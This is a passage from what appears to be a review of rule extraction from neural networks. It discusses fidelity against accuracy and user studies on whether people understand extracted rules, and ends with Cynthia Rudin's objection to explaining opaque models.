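The less accurate the network, the more often fidelity and accuracy conflict. Rules that always give the right answer have a fidelity equal to the network's accuracy. If the network is 99% accurate, the two goals conflict in only 1% of cases. If it is 80% accurate, perfect rules have a fidelity of 80%, and a researcher who selects for fidelity might reject them.

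An algorithm that Zhou and colleagues published in 2003 produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under some settings, and the reverse under others. The usual criteria, from Andrews and colleagues, require both fidelity and accuracy, along with comprehensibility and consistency (rules extracted after different training runs should classify the test cases alike), so they gave no basis for choosing between the settings. Zhou therefore advises researchers to drop fidelity if they want a good rule set, or accuracy if they want to explain the network.

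Accuracy still has a minor use when the aim is explanation, because a large gap between the rules' accuracy and the network's means that fidelity is low, as it was for the rules that Kodavanti and colleagues evolved for breast cancer. Someone looking for the network's faults cares most about the cases it gets wrong. Towell and Shavlik reported fidelity on those cases separately, and so found that their rules reproduced few of the network's mistakes.

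### Same answers, different reasons

Even perfect fidelity on every available case does not show which inputs a network uses. Suppose a bank's network decides on loans, and the data cover 1,000 applicants. Of these, 600 have a high income and own a home, and 400 have neither. The network approves the 600 and refuses the 400. At least four rules reproduce all its decisions:

| High income | Owns a home | Applicants | "If high income" | "If owns a home" | "If both" | "If either" |
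|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 600 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | 0 | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | 0 | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| no | no | 400 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

All four rules have 100% fidelity, but they lead to different advice for someone with a high income who rents, and they raise different questions about fairness. Adding more applicants of the same two kinds would not show which rule matches the network. Running the network on one applicant from each of the empty rows would, because each rule gives a different pair of answers there.

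Inputs in real data seldom match perfectly, but a strong correlation has nearly the same effect. If ten of the 1,000 applicants had one property without the other, a rule based on the wrong input could disagree with the network about at most those ten, so its fidelity would be at least 99%.

Well-chosen test examples can show which inputs matter, but not how the network combines them. Alexander and Mozer's network recognised figures with exactly two of six features by checking for "at least 2" and then ruling out "at least 3". Another network could have a separate unit for each of the 15 possible pairs and give the same answer for every figure. Any rule about the inputs alone would have the same fidelity to both networks. To tell them apart, a researcher needs rules about the hidden units, and ideally interventions like those in MechaRule.

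### Are fewer and shorter rules easier to understand?

Rule counts are supposed to measure how easily people can understand a rule set, but extraction papers seem to rarely test this on people. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define comprehensibility by the number and length of the rules, and they list no quality measure that involves a reader. They do not count how many of their 89 papers included a user study. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, surveyed 132 extraction methods and counted a language as symbolic only if both people and computers can interpret it. The user studies that exist tend to be small. Nine people tried *RuleMatrix* (2018), an interactive display, with a list of 20 extracted rules and answered most questions correctly. The study of semantic regexes had 24 participants.

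There are larger studies of rules as explanations, but most use rules that did not come from a network. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, mostly excluding people who had failed the practice questions. The rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept in the rules added about six seconds. Neither change significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions told people to prioritise accuracy over speed.

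A second per line is not much for ten lines, but if the trend continued, checking one case against the 396 rules that ECLAIRE extracted for MAGIC would take about seven minutes.

Lage and colleagues also found that when a condition recurred in several rules, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower if it had a name and a separate definition than if the rules spelled it out each time. This counts against keeping hidden units as named intermediate steps, as xDNN(ASP) does, at least for readers who want to apply the rules to a single case. But replacing hidden units with their definitions in a deep network can multiply the number of rules, which did not happen when the conditions were spelled out in this experiment.

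How an explanation is shortened also matters. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways to simplify rules about invented properties of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. One merges alternatives that lead to the same conclusion, such as a habitat of "water or mud". The other removes conditions that make no difference among the cases being considered, such as spiky leaves when every flower has them. For each domain, 99 participants saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations.

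People who saw merged conditions made significantly fewer errors than those who saw the full explanations. Removing conditions alone had no significant effect, but people who saw both changes were significantly faster and more accurate. The evidence is modest, since the overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and the four groups ranged from 15 to 44 people. Still, both changes shorten a rule set, and counting conditions would not distinguish between them.

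Changing only the layout of a rule set can make it much faster to use. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, gave 338 people the same 18 rules in one of four layouts. On one task, people took over 40 seconds per question when the rules were written as ordinary text. Lining up the conditions in columns, one for each feature, saved about 19 seconds, and accuracy stayed close to 100%. On a second task, it saved 7 to 11 seconds. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues found that people judging credit applications preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with the other formats.

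### How well people apply rules, and which ones they believe

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared small decision trees with lists of weights as explanations of two networks, one that predicts wine quality and one that predicts whether mushrooms are edible. The 340 participants predicted the network's answer, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The researchers chose the cases so that every explanation had a fidelity of 90%, which means that someone who applied the tree perfectly would have matched the network about 90% of the time. With the tree in view, participants matched the network 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine. From memory, they matched it 64% of the time for both.

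So a reader's errors can cause a greater loss than the errors in the rules. The loss may be greater among the general public, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test. Whether the trees had two levels or three made no significant difference, though this is a narrow range.

Neither format was better overall. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation predicted the network's answers better with trees (79%) than with weights (66%). On the wine data, weights were easier to remember, and participants more often succeeded with weights (44%) than with trees (27%) when they had to change one property of a wine to change the network's answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom data suited rules because its relationships are less linear.

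Readers may not notice when they have misunderstood an explanation. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 50 people explanations of a patient's risk of heart disease and asked which features the model had used. People made more errors with the more complex explanations, but did not rate them as significantly harder to understand. The complex explanations came from larger decision trees, with nine or ten leaves instead of six, but they also contained surprising conditions, such as a healthy weight in a rule for high risk. Size may therefore not be the only cause of the errors.

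People do not always find short rules more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people. In the first experiment, participants chose between a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule had a single condition about a mushroom's odour, and the long rule had four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores. People tended to prefer the longer rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, but showed no clear preference between short and long rules about films or traffic accidents.

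Some participants may have misread "and". When Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions to make sure they understood it, the preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities but remained for rules about mushrooms.

In another experiment, participants learned how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. They favoured rules that were right more often, but the number of cases had no detectable influence. An extracted rule based on three examples can easily be right every time, so how plausible people find a rule is a poor check on whether it describes the network.

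### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that researchers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Her argument is persuasive largely because of the limits of fidelity. If rules agree with a network in 90% of cases, a patient cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%. A hospital whose rules agreed with the network in every case could use the rules and discard the network.

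One reply is that the network may already be in use. If an auditor is examining a bank's past loan decisions, replacing the network with an interpretable model might improve future decisions but would not explain past refusals. For this purpose the rules need high fidelity on the network's mistakes as well, so the auditor should look at the separate fidelity figures.

The network may also be more accurate than any readable model. Ciatto and colleagues note that several experts have observed this trade-off. Zhou considers greater accuracy the main reason to start from a network, and would use another technique where the network isn't more accurate. This is close to Rudin's advice. The reply needs evidence in each case. The natural test is to compare the extracted rules with rules learned directly from the same data. The NeuroRule method of 1995 did well on such a test, with far fewer rules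 than a decision-tree program. If the extracted rules lose too much accuracy and the network stays in use, the patient's problem returns.

Interpretable models need explanation too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev made this point in a 2023 article that *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites alongside Rudin's. Experiments by Bin Rawshan and colleagues support it, since people misapplied even trees with two or three levels.

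Finally, researchers may want to study the network itself. They don't need ExplaiNN's rules to sort photographs or MechaRule's rules to add numbers. A pocket calculator is accurate and engineers understand it completely, but studying it wouldn't show how Qwen2-7B does arithmetic.
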